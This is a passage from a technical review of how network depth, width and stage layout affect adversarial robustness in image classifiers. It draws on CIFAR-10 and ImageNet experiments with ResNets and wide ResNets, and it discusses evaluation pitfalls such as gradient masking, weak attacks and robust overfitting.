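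On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a perturbation limit of 0.3, a plain network with 20 layers and a width of 256 could not fit the adversarial training data, but one with a width of 512 could. Ordinary training reached high accuracy at every depth and width tested. Depth therefore harmed plain networks by making them untrainable with adversarial training, which is a different problem from amplifying perturbations.

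A further result concerns capacity, which they measured with the Fisher–Rao norm, a score based on how strongly the output responds to the weights. After $t$ training steps, capacity is proportional to

$$L - \frac{tL^2}{N},$$

up to a constant in the second term. Depth raises the initial capacity but speeds up its loss. To keep $L^2/N$ constant, a network twice as deep would have to be four times as wide, with about 32 times as many weights.

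This is difficult to reconcile with Xie and Yuille's ImageNet series, in which robust accuracy kept rising with depth although the networks got no wider. The theory describes only the start of training, and Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that some of its predictions diverge from measured behaviour later in training. It also leaves out batch normalisation, which compensates for shrinking weights. Still, the reduction in weight variance suggests why depth might do less harm under adversarial training than the product bound implies, since such training penalises amplification directly.

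### Measured growth in plain and residual networks

In *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Cazenavette, Murdoch and Lucey compared residual networks with "chain" networks, which had the same layers and number of parameters but no shortcuts. Their theory predicts that depth helps. It treats each layer as reconstructing its input from a small number of filters, which is more stable when the filters overlap less. Extra layers and shortcuts lower the minimum possible overlap. The theory has the same weakness as the Lipschitz argument, because a trained network may not get near that minimum.

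On CIFAR-10, Cazenavette and colleagues' residual networks became more robust as they grew deeper, and deep residual networks were generally more robust than deep chain networks. But in the wider of the two sets of networks, which had 8 channels in the first stage, the chain networks with 18 and 24 convolutional layers were more robust than the residual ones. The researchers noticed that these residual networks reached zero training loss very quickly, and suggested that they had missed the later part of training, when robustness usually improved most. This explanation is doubtful, because in another of their experiments an ordinary feed-forward network became less robust as training continued.

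The attack was also weak. It took a single gradient step against networks that had no adversarial training, and PGD, which takes several steps, might have erased the differences. The deepest chain networks were hard to train, which could account for part of their low scores.

*Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (Kent, 2022) measured amplification directly. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference in starting conditions grows roughly exponentially with time, and Kent treated a network's layers as the time steps of such a system. His susceptibility ratio is the change in a network's output divided by the change in its input, under a five-step attack that tries to make the output change as large as possible. He averaged the ratio over images and attack sizes with a geometric mean, so it describes typical attacked images rather than the worst case, which a Lipschitz constant would measure.

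For residual networks trained on Food-101, a set of food photographs in 101 classes, depth made little difference.

| Network | Susceptibility ratio |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 781 |
| ResNet-34 | 791 |
| ResNet-50 | 854 |
| ResNet-101 | 893 |
| ResNet-152 | 847 |

ResNet-152 has more than eight times as many layers as ResNet-18, but its ratio is only 8% higher and is lower than ResNet-101's. From one set of attacked images, Kent calculated that changes grew by a factor of about 1.44 per layer in ResNet-18. At that rate, the ratio for ResNet-152 would be around $10^{24}$. One would expect the small increase if each branch contributes less when there are more branches, but Kent did not measure the branches separately.

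He also built plain networks, with batch normalisation but no shortcuts, to isolate the effect of depth. The table gives the ratios for his narrowest and widest versions.

| Layers | Random weights, 32 channels | Random weights, 256 channels | Trained, 32 channels | Trained, 256 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 579 | 577 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.61 | 1,470 | 1,696 |
| 8 | 2.79 | 1.28 | 2,144 | 2,371 |
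| 16 | 15.5 | 7.12 | 2,361 | 2,846 |
| 32 | 109 | 92.4 | 3,163 | 3,257 |
| 64 | 96.0 | 48.7 | 2,046 | 2,472 |

With random weights and 32 channels, the ratio grew by an average factor of 1.18 per layer between 2 and 32 layers. This growth is roughly exponential, but far slower than a factor of 2.83 per layer. After training, the same increase in depth raised the ratio by a factor of only 5.5, and most of that came from the first few layers. In both cases, the ratio then fell between 32 and 64 layers, which Kent did not explain. Width had no consistent effect after training.

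Training raised the ratio far more than depth did. A trained two-layer network had a higher ratio than any of the random networks. Kent tested the random networks on noise and the trained ones on photographs, so some of the difference may come from the images. A classifier has to give different answers to fairly similar photographs, which requires it to magnify some of the differences between them.

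Kent's networks with higher ratios tended to be less robust, with a correlation of −0.91 between the ratio and accuracy under attack at one perturbation size. He used only images that every trained network classified correctly, so differences in clean accuracy can't explain the correlation. His plain network with two layers resisted attacks about as well as the ResNets, which had similar ratios despite being much deeper.

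Kent's summary that susceptibility grows significantly with depth fits his plain networks up to 32 layers, but not his residual networks, where the highest ratio is only 14% above the lowest. He did not test adversarial training. The evidence for amplification is therefore strongest in plain and untrained networks, and weakest in the deep residual networks that people use in practice.

### Amplification and the gain from a defence

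If amplification limits robust accuracy, the gain $G(d)$ should depend on where a defence acts. A denoiser acts before the first layer, so any perturbation it fails to remove passes through the whole network. Its gain would shrink with depth if deeper networks amplify that remaining perturbation more. A defence that lowers every layer's amplification factor could become more effective with depth. Cutting each factor by 5% reduces their product by 23% over five layers and by 83% over 34.

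Both predictions assume that the factors multiply from layer to layer, but Kent's residual networks show little sign of this. The 5% cut also does not improve robustness if the gaps between class scores shrink in the same proportion. Batch normalisation further limits defences that modify convolutional weights, because it cancels any uniform reduction in the weights just before it. These defences must therefore change the relative values of the weights to improve robustness.

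## The view that the placement of layers matters more than their number

The blocks of a WRN differ in resolution and width from stage to stage, so the effect of adding a residual block may depend on where it is placed. The arguments from capacity and amplification don't account for this because they are based on total depth alone. Huang and colleagues varied the depth of each stage separately to find out where extra blocks help.

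### A grid of 125 networks

The study varied the number of blocks in WRN-34-10, which has five in each of its three stages (5-5-5). Each stage could have 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks, giving 125 combinations. The study trained all of them adversarially on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy under 20-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

The most robust network was 9-7-1, at about 54%. The standard 5-5-5 reached about 52% and ranked 45th. The five best networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage, and the best four had seven or nine in the second.

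9-7-1 has 22.2 million parameters, about half as many as 5-5-5, but it has 17 blocks instead of 15, which makes it four layers deeper and adds about 13% to its computation. It has fewer parameters because its last stage has four fewer blocks, and each block in that stage has 7.4 million.

Huang and colleagues also concluded that more parameters do not necessarily improve robustness, since networks with over 80 million were less robust than some with 20 million. This is largely the same finding as the one about placement, because counting the weights shows that every network in the grid with more than 80 million parameters has nine blocks in its last stage.

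Among networks with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy differed by up to 6 points. Placement may not explain all of this difference, because networks of equal size in this grid can also differ greatly in depth. For example, a 1-1-3 network has the same number of parameters as a 9-7-1 network but only five blocks instead of 17.

A better test of placement changed one stage at a time and kept the other two at five blocks. Removing blocks from the first or second stage lowered robust accuracy, but removing them from the last stage raised it. The last stage is still useful, because removing it entirely (5-5-0) lowered robust accuracy by 2 points compared with WRN-34-10.

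Width followed a similar pattern. Reducing the last stage's widening factor from 10 to 4 gave 55.0% robust accuracy with 17.1 million parameters, but reducing it to 2 made the network less robust. Huang and colleagues then combined their five best depth settings with their five best width settings. None of the 25 combinations beat the simpler 10-10-4 widths, so they used this width rule, with five blocks in every stage, for the rest of their experiments.

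With a narrower last stage, overall size made little difference to robust accuracy. Halving all three widths gave a network with 4.3 million parameters and 54.1% robust accuracy, while doubling them gave one with 68.1 million parameters and 55.4%. The larger network was 1.3 points more accurate with about sixteen times as many parameters.

### Amplification within each stage

Huang and colleagues attributed these results to how strongly each stage amplifies perturbations. For every test image, they ran PGD, added up the absolute changes in a block's output and divided the sum by the largest change to any pixel value. The average of this ratio over the images is an empirical Lipschitz constant. It covers only the perturbations that the attack found, so it can be far below the true constant.

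The constant rose from block to block within each stage, then fell at the start of the next, where the resolution halves. The fall may be partly an artefact of the measure, which sums over all output values. In WRN-34-10, the number of these values drops from 163,840 in the first stage to 81,920 in the second and 40,960 in the third. The constant for the whole network avoids this problem because the network always outputs ten class scores, though it still depends on their scale.

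Shrinking the last stage lowered the constant for the whole network, and more images kept their predicted class under attack. Narrowing the first stage lowered the constants in that stage but not at the output. Narrowing the second stage lowered the constants both in that stage and at the output, but robust accuracy did not improve.

Less amplification is therefore not enough. Huang and colleagues suggested that the early stages need their capacity to learn from adversarial examples, and that the last stage, being closest to the output, affects it most directly. Both parts are conjectures, and the Gaussian-weight bound suggests the opposite.

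### AutoAttack and other networks

The grid used only PGD, but Huang and colleagues also tested the width rule under AutoAttack. They compared WRN-34-12 with WRN-34-R, which has widening factors of 20, 20 and 8 and a similar number of parameters. In VGG-11, they cut the last stage from 512 channels to 205. The table gives robust accuracy at the point in training where each network did best under PGD. CIFAR-100 images are like those in CIFAR-10 but fall into 100 classes.

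| Network and training | Dataset | Standard | Reconfigured | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 39.84% | 40.65% | 0.81 |
| WRN-34, standard adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 49.18% | 50.03% | 0.85 |
| WRN-34, TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 51.83% | 53.46% | 1.63 |
| WRN-34, MART | CIFAR-10 | 51.21% | 52.48% | 1.27 |
| WRN-34, 500,000 extra images | CIFAR-10 | 60.96% | 61.56% | 0.60 |
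| WRN-34, standard adversarial training | CIFAR-100 | 24.42% | 25.20% | 0.78 |
| WRN-34, TRADES | CIFAR-100 | 24.85% | 25.23% | 0.38 |
| WRN-34, MART | CIFAR-100 | 26.92% | 28.63% | 1.71 |

MART is a variant of adversarial training that emphasizes images the network already misclassifies. Every result improved, but most by around one point. On ImageNet, the rule raised ResNet-50's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 30.5% to 31.1% with perturbations limited to 4/255.

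The same experiments included DenseNet-121 and a network found by automated search. The two reconfigured networks have identical published AutoAttack results, to two decimal places, at both checkpoints, and their results under Carlini and Wagner's attack also match. At least one set probably contains a copying error, so these results are not reliable evidence that the rule works on other networks.

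Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), a different group, repeated the TRADES comparison with three training runs per network in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*. They found a gain of 1.26 points, close to the original 1.63. They also found that WRN-34-R requires much more computation than the network it replaces.

| Network | Parameters | Operations per image | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
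|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 million | 9.6 billion | 51.97% |
| WRN-34-R | 68.1 million | 19.1 billion | 53.23% |
| WRN-46-14 | 128 million | 18.6 billion | 52.63% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 38.8 billion | 52.80% |

WRN-34-R has as many parameters as WRN-34-12 but needs twice as much computation, because it moves width into the early stages, where each weight requires more multiplications. It leads WRN-46-14, which needs about the same computation, by only 0.6 points, but it beats WRN-70-16 with half the computation and a quarter of the parameters.

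Reduced overfitting could also explain the gain, because the rule shrinks the stage that holds most of the weights. On CIFAR-10, the gain was larger at the end of training, when overfitting is worse, for both TRADES (2.4 points) and MART (2.2 points). The gain was smallest when training included 500,000 additional images. Standard adversarial training does not fit this explanation, because its gain was slightly smaller at the end.

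### Scaling depth and width together

Huang, Lu and colleagues searched a larger grid. They trained networks at 343 depth settings, with 2 to 11 blocks in each stage and 16 to 70 layers in total, and separately at 512 width settings. They found no substantial correlation between robust accuracy and either total depth or total width.

Extra blocks may still have an effect. If a block helps in the first two stages and harms in the last, the effects partly cancel when a grid varies all three stages. The slight improvement with depth that Gowal and colleagues found is compatible with this, because the WRNs in their grid grew by the same number of blocks in every stage.

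They also ranked the networks separately at each total depth. This tests placement more cleanly than comparing networks with equal numbers of parameters, because it keeps the number of layers fixed and the computation about the same. The highest-ranked networks had most of their blocks split evenly between the first two stages, while the lowest-ranked had more blocks in the last stage. Averaging the best networks gave a depth rule of 2:2:1, and the same procedure gave 2:2.5:1 for the widening factors.

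The next experiment fixed the computation and traded width for depth. The measure was

$$r_D = \frac{\sum D_i}{\sum D_i + \sum W_i},$$

where $D_i$ is the number of blocks in stage $i$ and $W_i$ is its widening factor. Robust accuracy rose until $r_D$ reached about 0.7, then fell quickly. Standard WRNs are far below that value. WRN-28-10 has 12 blocks and widening factors that sum to 30, so its $r_D$ is 0.29, and WRN-70-16 has 0.41. At equal computation, then, the better networks were much deeper and narrower than the usual ones, up to a limit.

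The smallest network built with the full rule, WRN-A1, has 14-14-7 blocks and widening factors of 5, 7 and 3. It was more robust than WRN-70-16, although it has a fourteenth of the parameters and uses an eighth of the computation. WRN-A1 has 35 blocks and WRN-70-16 has 33, so the number of layers cannot explain the difference in robustness. WRN-A1 has relatively fewer blocks in the last stage and is much narrower throughout.

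Huang, Lu and colleagues then added a new kind of residual block. They reported robust accuracies of 54.4% to 56.3% under AutoAttack with TRADES, compared with 51.7% to 52.8% for standard WRNs of similar computation. These gains combine the effects of the scaling rule and the new block.

Another pair of their results suggests that, at the largest size, the scaling rule did not measurably improve robustness once the new block was in place. With equal stages of 11 blocks and a widening factor of 16, the new block alone raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 56.8% to 60.5%. The largest network with both changes used the same computation and scored 60.3%. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, the two networks scored 57.8% and 57.9%. Rearranging the stages according to the rule did, however, cut the number of parameters from 270 million to 147 million.

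### ImageNet and networks with more stages

Both grids used networks with three stages, whereas residual networks for ImageNet usually have four. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, looked for a rule that would apply to any number of stages. They defined a width-to-depth ratio

$$\text{WD} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i},$$

where $n$ is the number of stages and $W_i$ is now the number of channels in a stage's 3 × 3 convolutions, instead of its widening factor. The sum leaves out the last stage, on the grounds that earlier work had already shown the benefit of shrinking it.

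Researchers randomly sampled networks with three to six stages, kept them near ResNet-50's size of 26 million parameters, and trained them on ImageNet with a fast form of adversarial training. Accuracy on clean images and under PGD fell as the ratio of width to depth increased. With ratios near zero, training became unstable and robustness fell. The best tenth of the networks at all three perturbation limits had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, compared with 32 for ResNet-50.

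Rebuilding ResNet-50 with 5-8-13-1 blocks and narrower early stages brought the ratio to 9.0 and barely changed the number of parameters. Accuracy under ten-step PGD with a limit of 4/255 rose from 30.6% to 33.9%. This gain is much too large to be chance, since standard deviations over repeated training and testing were at most 0.15 points.

Peng and colleagues raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.0% to 44.1% for ResNet-50 and from 39.8% to 46.3% for ResNet-101. But their modified networks also had a different first layer, a mechanism for reweighting channels and a smoother activation function. When they added the changes step by step and tested the network with PGD, depth and width accounted for 3.3 of the 9.1 points gained.

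They applied the same set of changes to WRNs on CIFAR-10. The table shows the gains under AutoAttack, in percentage points, with standard adversarial training and with one million synthetic images added.

| Original network | Standard adversarial training | With one million synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 3.51 | 3.45 |
| WRN-34-12 | 2.43 | 2.88 |
| WRN-70-16 | 1.94 | 1.31 |

The gain was smaller in larger networks. With 50 million synthetic images, WRN-70-16 improved by 0.38 points, from 70.69% to 71.07%. On WRN-28-10, the gain depended heavily on the training loss and fell to 0.31 points with TRADES. The million extra images barely changed the gain on WRN-28-10, which suggests that overfitting is not the main explanation, at least for the changes taken together.

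These comparisons match parameter counts, but the modified networks need more computation, which may account for some of the gain. Peng and colleagues' version of WRN-34-12 has 43 blocks instead of 15, with a widening factor of 9, and its convolutions need about 1.6 times as much computation as the original's. For the other two networks in the table, the ratio is 1.8 for WRN-28-10 and 1.5 for WRN-70-16.

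### Where the rules disagree

Applying Peng and colleagues' ratio to networks from all three projects shows how different their designs are.

| Network | Blocks per stage | Channels per stage | WD ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-12 | 5-5-5 | 192-384-768 | 57.6 |
| Best depth setting in the first grid | 9-7-1 | 160-320-640 | 31.7 |
| WRN-34-R | 5-5-5 | 320-640-512 | 96.0 |
| WRN-A1 | 14-14-7 | 80-224-192 | 10.9 |
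| Peng and colleagues' version of WRN-34-12 | 18-20-5 | 144-288-576 | 11.2 |

WRN-A1 was designed using CIFAR-10 but falls within the range that Peng and colleagues found on ImageNet. WRN-34-R is further outside that range than the standard network, yet it is more robust. The ratio cannot reflect the narrowing of the last stage, which WRN-34-R relies on.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each group held fixed. Huang, Wang and colleagues, who trained the first grid, compared WRN-34-R with a network that had the same number of parameters, so the comparison did not penalize the extra computation in its wide early stages. Huang, Lu and colleagues held computation fixed when they traded depth against width. Computation grows with the square of the width but only in proportion to the number of blocks, so narrowing a network frees enough computation to deepen it by a larger factor.

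They also disagree about whether changing depth and width together helps. Huang, Wang and colleagues found no benefit, but every combination they tried narrowed the last stage of a network that already had few blocks there. They kept the first two stages at full width and never used more than nine blocks in a stage, so they did not test the deep, narrow networks that later did well.

On block placement, all three groups agree only that the last stage should have the fewest blocks. Two of them found this, while Peng and colleagues built it into their networks without testing it separately. Calling the other stages "early" is misleading for ImageNet networks. Peng and colleagues' rebuilt ResNet-50 has 13 of its 27 blocks in the third of four stages. ResNet-152, the starting point for the series that ended with ResNet-638, already has 36 of its 50 blocks there and only three in the last stage.

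Placement has a clear effect in these experiments, but the gain over standard networks is modest. The width rule added about a point under AutoAttack, less than a tenth of the 15.1-point rise that Gowal and colleagues obtained by changing data, training and size together. The WRN-94-16 that led RobustBench in April 2026 appears to use the ordinary layout, since three equal stages of 15 blocks give 94 layers.

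### Masking early and late layers

A defence's effect can also depend on where in the network it is applied. In *Random Mask* (2020), Luo, Cai and colleagues permanently switched off randomly chosen positions in the channels of some layers before training. They trained ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images, without adversarial training. They divided the network into an early part, made up of the first convolution and the next two groups of layers, and a late part, made up of the remaining two groups. The results with 70% of positions switched off were as follows.

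| Masked layers | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transferred PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.33% | 2.96% |
| Early | 91.83% | 47.76% |
| Late | 94.61% | 3.24% |
| Early and late | 89.78% | 32.72% |

Masking the early layers helped much more than masking the late ones, and masking both helped less than masking the early layers alone. Luo and colleagues argued that masks make each filter sensitive to where features appear in the image. In late layers, each position depends on a large part of the image, so its location carries less information.

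The intervention removes part of the early stages' output, so the result doesn't clearly add support for giving those stages more capacity. Dropping whole channels from the early layers at the same rate gave only 7.5% accuracy under the same attack, so the pattern of the masks mattered more than the amount removed.

The attack was also weak. Luo and colleagues generated the adversarial examples against a separate DenseNet-121, then tested whether they fooled the masked ResNet-18. An attacker who knows the masked network can use that network's gradients instead. Under such an attack, with PGD at the lower perturbation limit of 8/255, early masking raised accuracy only from 0.02% to 3.28%. The table therefore shows where masks interfere with transferred examples, but gives little evidence about robust accuracy against an informed attacker.

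Luo and colleagues also applied early masks to deeper networks. Under the same transferred attack, masking raised ResNet-18's accuracy by 44.8 points and ResNet-50's by 34.4. In ResNet-50 they masked the 3 × 3 convolutions but not the 1 × 1 convolutions, so the smaller gain may come from masking a smaller share of the layers.

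## Whether a shrinking gain is real

Luo and colleagues' masks added about 10 points less to ResNet-50 than to ResNet-18. The defence may become less effective with depth, but a gain can also shrink because the undefended network improved, because the attack worked better on one network than on the other, or because the training settings suited only one of them. A weak attack can also make a defence that does nothing at any depth appear to give a large, steady gain.

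### The same effect on a stronger baseline

In this invented example, a defence is added to a shallow network and to a deep one.

| | Shallow network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy without the defence | 30% | 50% |
| Robust accuracy with the defence | 40% | 58% |
| Gain | 10 points | 8 points |
| Share of errors removed | 14.3% | 16.0% |
| Ratio of the two accuracies | 1.33 | 1.16 |

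The share of errors removed is

$$s = \frac{R_{\text{with}} - R_{\text{without}}}{1 - R_{\text{without}}},$$

which gives 10/70 for the shallow network and 8/50 for the deep one. A defence that removed 14.3% of errors at every depth would gain only 7.1 points in the deep network, because there are fewer errors left to remove. The measured 8 points are therefore slightly more than a constant effect would produce, although the gain fell and the ratio of accuracies fell too.

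The gain in points measures how many more images the network classifies correctly under attack. The share of errors removed is better for judging whether the defence is still as effective, but it treats all errors as equally easy to remove. The images that a deep network still gets wrong under attack may be the hardest ones. Some are also images that it gets wrong without any attack, which a defence will rarely correct. If both networks in the example had a clean accuracy of 85%, the defence could realistically recover only 55 points in one and 35 in the other, and its gains would be 18.2% and 22.9% of those amounts.

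Better training can also strengthen a baseline. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) compared standard adversarial training with TRADES on WRN-28-10, using PGD with the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit. It measured robust accuracy at its peak during training and at the end.

| Training method | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 56.8% | 48.6% |
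| TRADES | 55.0% | 49.4% |

TRADES is 0.8 points ahead of standard training at the end of training but 1.8 points behind when both are measured at their peaks. Its peak is 6.4 points above the final result of standard training, though most of that lead comes from stopping early. The ranking also depends on the attack, since TRADES was ahead at the peak in Huang and colleagues' AutoAttack tests.

### Gradient masking

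If a defence's gradients mislead the attack, measured robust accuracy can be far too high. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on this effect. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes three reasons an attacker may be unable to get useful gradients from a defended network. Some defences include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others are random, so the gradient changes each time the attacker computes it. Others involve very deep computation, in which gradients vanish or explode on the way back to the image. Defences that run a network repeatedly, feeding each output into the next run, are especially prone to this because the repeated runs act as one extremely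 deep network.

PixelDefend is an example of the third kind. It uses a generative model to shift each image towards a more probable one before classification, and its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46%. Athalye and colleagues attacked it by running the defence normally but computing gradients as if it left the image unchanged, which reduced accuracy to 9%.

Masking can even make a loss look like a gain. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a string of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to reach 80% robust accuracy, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. Under a better attack it scored 30%, so the apparent gain of about 30 points was actually a loss of about 20.

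Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs:

- a single gradient step succeeds more often than an attack with many steps;
- an attack without access to the network's gradients succeeds more often than one with access;
- an attack with no perturbation limit fails on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses;
- raising the perturbation limit does not make the attack more successful.

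A defence that shows none of these signs may still be unsound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticised researchers for treating the list as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that inject noise.

Masking distorts a comparison across depths when it affects some networks more than others. If it inflates only the shallow defended network's score, the gain will seem to disappear with depth even though there never was one. If it inflates only the deep defended network's score, a defence that has stopped working will seem to scale well.

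### Averaging over randomness

A randomised defence draws new random numbers $r$ each time it classifies an image. An attacker may know their distribution but can't know the next draw, so the perturbation has to work for most draws. The attacker therefore needs the gradient of the average loss, which equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r[L(x, r)] = \mathbb{E}_r[\nabla_x L(x, r)] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(x, r_i).$$

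With $k = 1$, the attacker follows a gradient that fits one draw and may be wrong for the next. Averaging $k$ independent draws reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the attacker needs enough draws to get the sign right. If the true gradient for one colour value is 1 and the defence adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3, a single draw has the correct sign 63% of the time, an average of 10 draws 85%, and an average of 100 draws more than 99.9%.

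Athalye and colleagues used this method against stochastic activation pruning, which randomly sets some of the outputs in every layer to zero. Its creators had tested the defence with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step and corrected a numerical fault in the gradient calculation, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a limit of about 8/255. Accuracy was below 10% even when an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image all ten times it was tested. Another defence randomly resized and padded ImageNet images. Its creators had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible, but averaging reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

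An attacker may need more draws against a deeper network. If a defence adds noise in every layer, a deeper network has more sources of noise, and the gradient may become noisier. In the calculation above, doubling the noise reduces the success of a ten-draw average from 85% to 70%, and getting back to 85% takes 40 draws. An experimenter who uses ten draws at every depth could then mistake a weaker attack for a defence that improves with depth. The same caution applies to Bayesian networks that draw new weights for each prediction.

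### Too few attack steps

A short attack can make a network seem much more robust than it is, as happened with adversarial logit pairing. This method trains a network on both clean and adversarial images, and penalizes differences between the class scores, or logits, of an image and its adversarial version. Xie and Yuille re-implemented it on ImageNet with the original paper's settings and a perturbation limit of 16/255. Their ResNet-101 had a robust accuracy of 38.1% against ten steps of PGD, but 2.1% against 2,000 steps. With some other training settings, the ten-step accuracy rose to about 50% while the 2,000-step accuracy fell below 1%.

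The apparent benefit of logit pairing also depends on the attack used in training and on the baseline. The table gives ResNet-152's accuracy under a 2,000-step attack for three training methods.

| Steps in the training attack | Clean and adversarial images | The same with logit pairing | Adversarial images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 35.9% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 3.3% | 36.8% |
| 20 | 13.6% | 19.2% | 38.2% |
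| 30 | 20.9% | 23.0% | 39.2% |

Logit pairing gains between 0.1 and 5.6 points over the baseline most similar to it, but it is at least 16 points worse than training without the clean images. A paper that tested only the first baseline could therefore report a gain for a method that nobody should use in this setting.

An attack has enough steps when adding more no longer lowers accuracy, which can happen before 2,000 steps. Accuracy stopped falling for the networks trained only on adversarial images, but not for those trained on both clean and adversarial images, with or without logit pairing. A study of depth needs to check this for every network, because a number of steps that is enough for a shallow network may be too few for a deep one.

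### Robust overfitting in larger networks

Rice and colleagues coined the term "robust overfitting" for the decline in robust accuracy on new images late in adversarial training. It often starts soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, and it lowered WRN-28-10's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.2 points. On ImageNet, they continued training a released ResNet-50 with a limit of 4/255, and its robust accuracy fell from a peak of 37.3% to 14.5%.

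In an experiment with WRNs of many widths, the gap between the peak and the end of training was large at every width, but wider networks still reached a higher peak. Measuring larger networks only at the end of training can therefore hide part of their advantage. The experiment did not vary depth.

Under the same training schedule, this problem can appear in one network but not another. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES with its default schedule of 100 passes through the data, a WRN declined but ResNet-18 did not. They suggested that the short schedule acted as early stopping and that the smaller network had less capacity to overfit. With a longer schedule, both networks declined. A comparison at the end of the short schedule would therefore include the decline only for the larger network.

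A method that reduces overfitting can appear to improve robustness when the baseline has trained for too long. Cutout, which hides a random square of each training image, gave ResNet-18 a robust accuracy of 51.2% at the end of training. Standard adversarial training reached 53.1% with early stopping, using 1,000 held-out training images to choose the stopping point. Cutout and standard training both peaked at 53.3%, so cutout's gain at the end of training came from delaying the decline after the peak. If deeper networks overfit more, such a gain could grow with depth even if the best network became no more robust.

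### Settings tuned on the small network

Researchers usually choose the strength of a defence on a small network, where trying many values takes less computation, and may then use the same value on a deep one, where its effect can differ. If a defence adds a penalty for every layer and each layer contributes equally, the total penalty is almost seven times as large in a 34-layer network as in a five-layer one. The defence may then do worse in the deep network only because it is too strong.

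Ordinary training settings also affect robust accuracy. In Rice and colleagues' tests, ResNet-18's peak robust accuracy ranged from 49.0% to 54.0% when only the starting or later learning rate changed. That 5-point range is larger than many published gains over adversarial training. If the learning rate is tuned for the defended network but not for the baseline, tuning alone can explain the difference between them.

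### Deep Defense

*Deep Defense* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2018) reported gains on several networks, and two of these gains are sometimes taken to suggest that the benefit shrinks with depth. The method builds an attack called DeepFool into training. DeepFool approximates the network by a linear function near the image, moves the image to the nearest decision boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the predicted class changes. The measure of robustness, $\rho$, is the length of the resulting perturbation divided by the length of the image. For each correctly classified image, Deep Defense adds a penalty proportional to $e^{-c\rho}$, which is largest for images close to the boundary.

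The table compares the improvement in average $\rho$ with robust accuracy under PGD. The PGD perturbation limits were 0.1 on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 limit is about a third of the usual one.

| Dataset and network | Improvement in $\rho$ | PGD accuracy without / with the defence | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected network | 2.0 times | 1.2% / 33.2% | 32.0 | 32% |
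| MNIST, LeNet | 1.4 times | 26.2% / 64.5% | 38.4 | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 2.1 times | 21.3% / 45.1% | 23.7 | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network | 1.3 times | 34.4% / 51.1% | 16.7 | 25% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 1.5 times | not reported | – | – |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 1.5 times | not reported | – | – |

ConvNet is a plain convolutional network, and Network-in-Network adds 1 × 1 convolutions between the ordinary ones. $\rho$ improved much less on Network-in-Network, but its undefended version was already 1.6 times as robust as ConvNet's, and the two defended networks had similar values of $\rho$, 0.056 and 0.053. Network-in-Network also gained less under PGD, both in percentage points and as a share of errors, so its stronger baseline doesn't explain all of the difference.

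The different settings of $c$ may explain some of the rest. Yan and colleagues used $c = 25$ for ConvNet and $c = 70$ for Network-in-Network, and in their tests on LeNet, a larger $c$ favoured clean accuracy over robustness. The penalty pushes an image away from the boundary with a strength proportional to $c\,e^{-c\rho}$. At the undefended networks' average values of $\rho$, this push is about 3.5 times weaker for Network-in-Network. These results are not enough to determine how much of the smaller gain comes from the network and how much from $c$.

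The other pairs don't show a consistent decline either. On MNIST, LeNet gained less in $\rho$ than the fully connected network but more under PGD. AlexNet has eight weight layers and ResNet-18 has eighteen, yet both improved by a factor of about 1.5 under DeepFool with the same penalty settings. ResNet-18 did so after one pass through the training data, compared with ten for AlexNet. DeepFool was also the attack used in training, and Deep Defense reports no PGD results for the ImageNet networks. The paper is therefore good evidence that gains vary in size between networks, but weak evidence that depth reduces them.

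### Depth under random noise

Cheng and Hu (2020), in *Architectural Resilience to Foreground-and-Background Adversarial Noise*, trained ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers on MNIST digits, then changed up to 200 pixels per image. The noise altered random pixels, turned white pixels black, turned black pixels white, or changed pixels along the edges of the digit. They reported that deeper networks generally withstood the noise better, but that the improvement shrank as depth increased.

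For three of the four kinds of noise, the main improvement came between 34 and 50 layers, which Cheng and Hu interpreted as a threshold. But a standard ResNet also changes from two convolutions per block to three at that point, so depth is not the only possible explanation. Their comparison with other networks is also hard to explain by depth alone. With 200 edge pixels changed, a network with one hidden layer classified 60.9% of digits correctly, compared with 39.7% for ResNet-50 and 73.2% for VGG-19.

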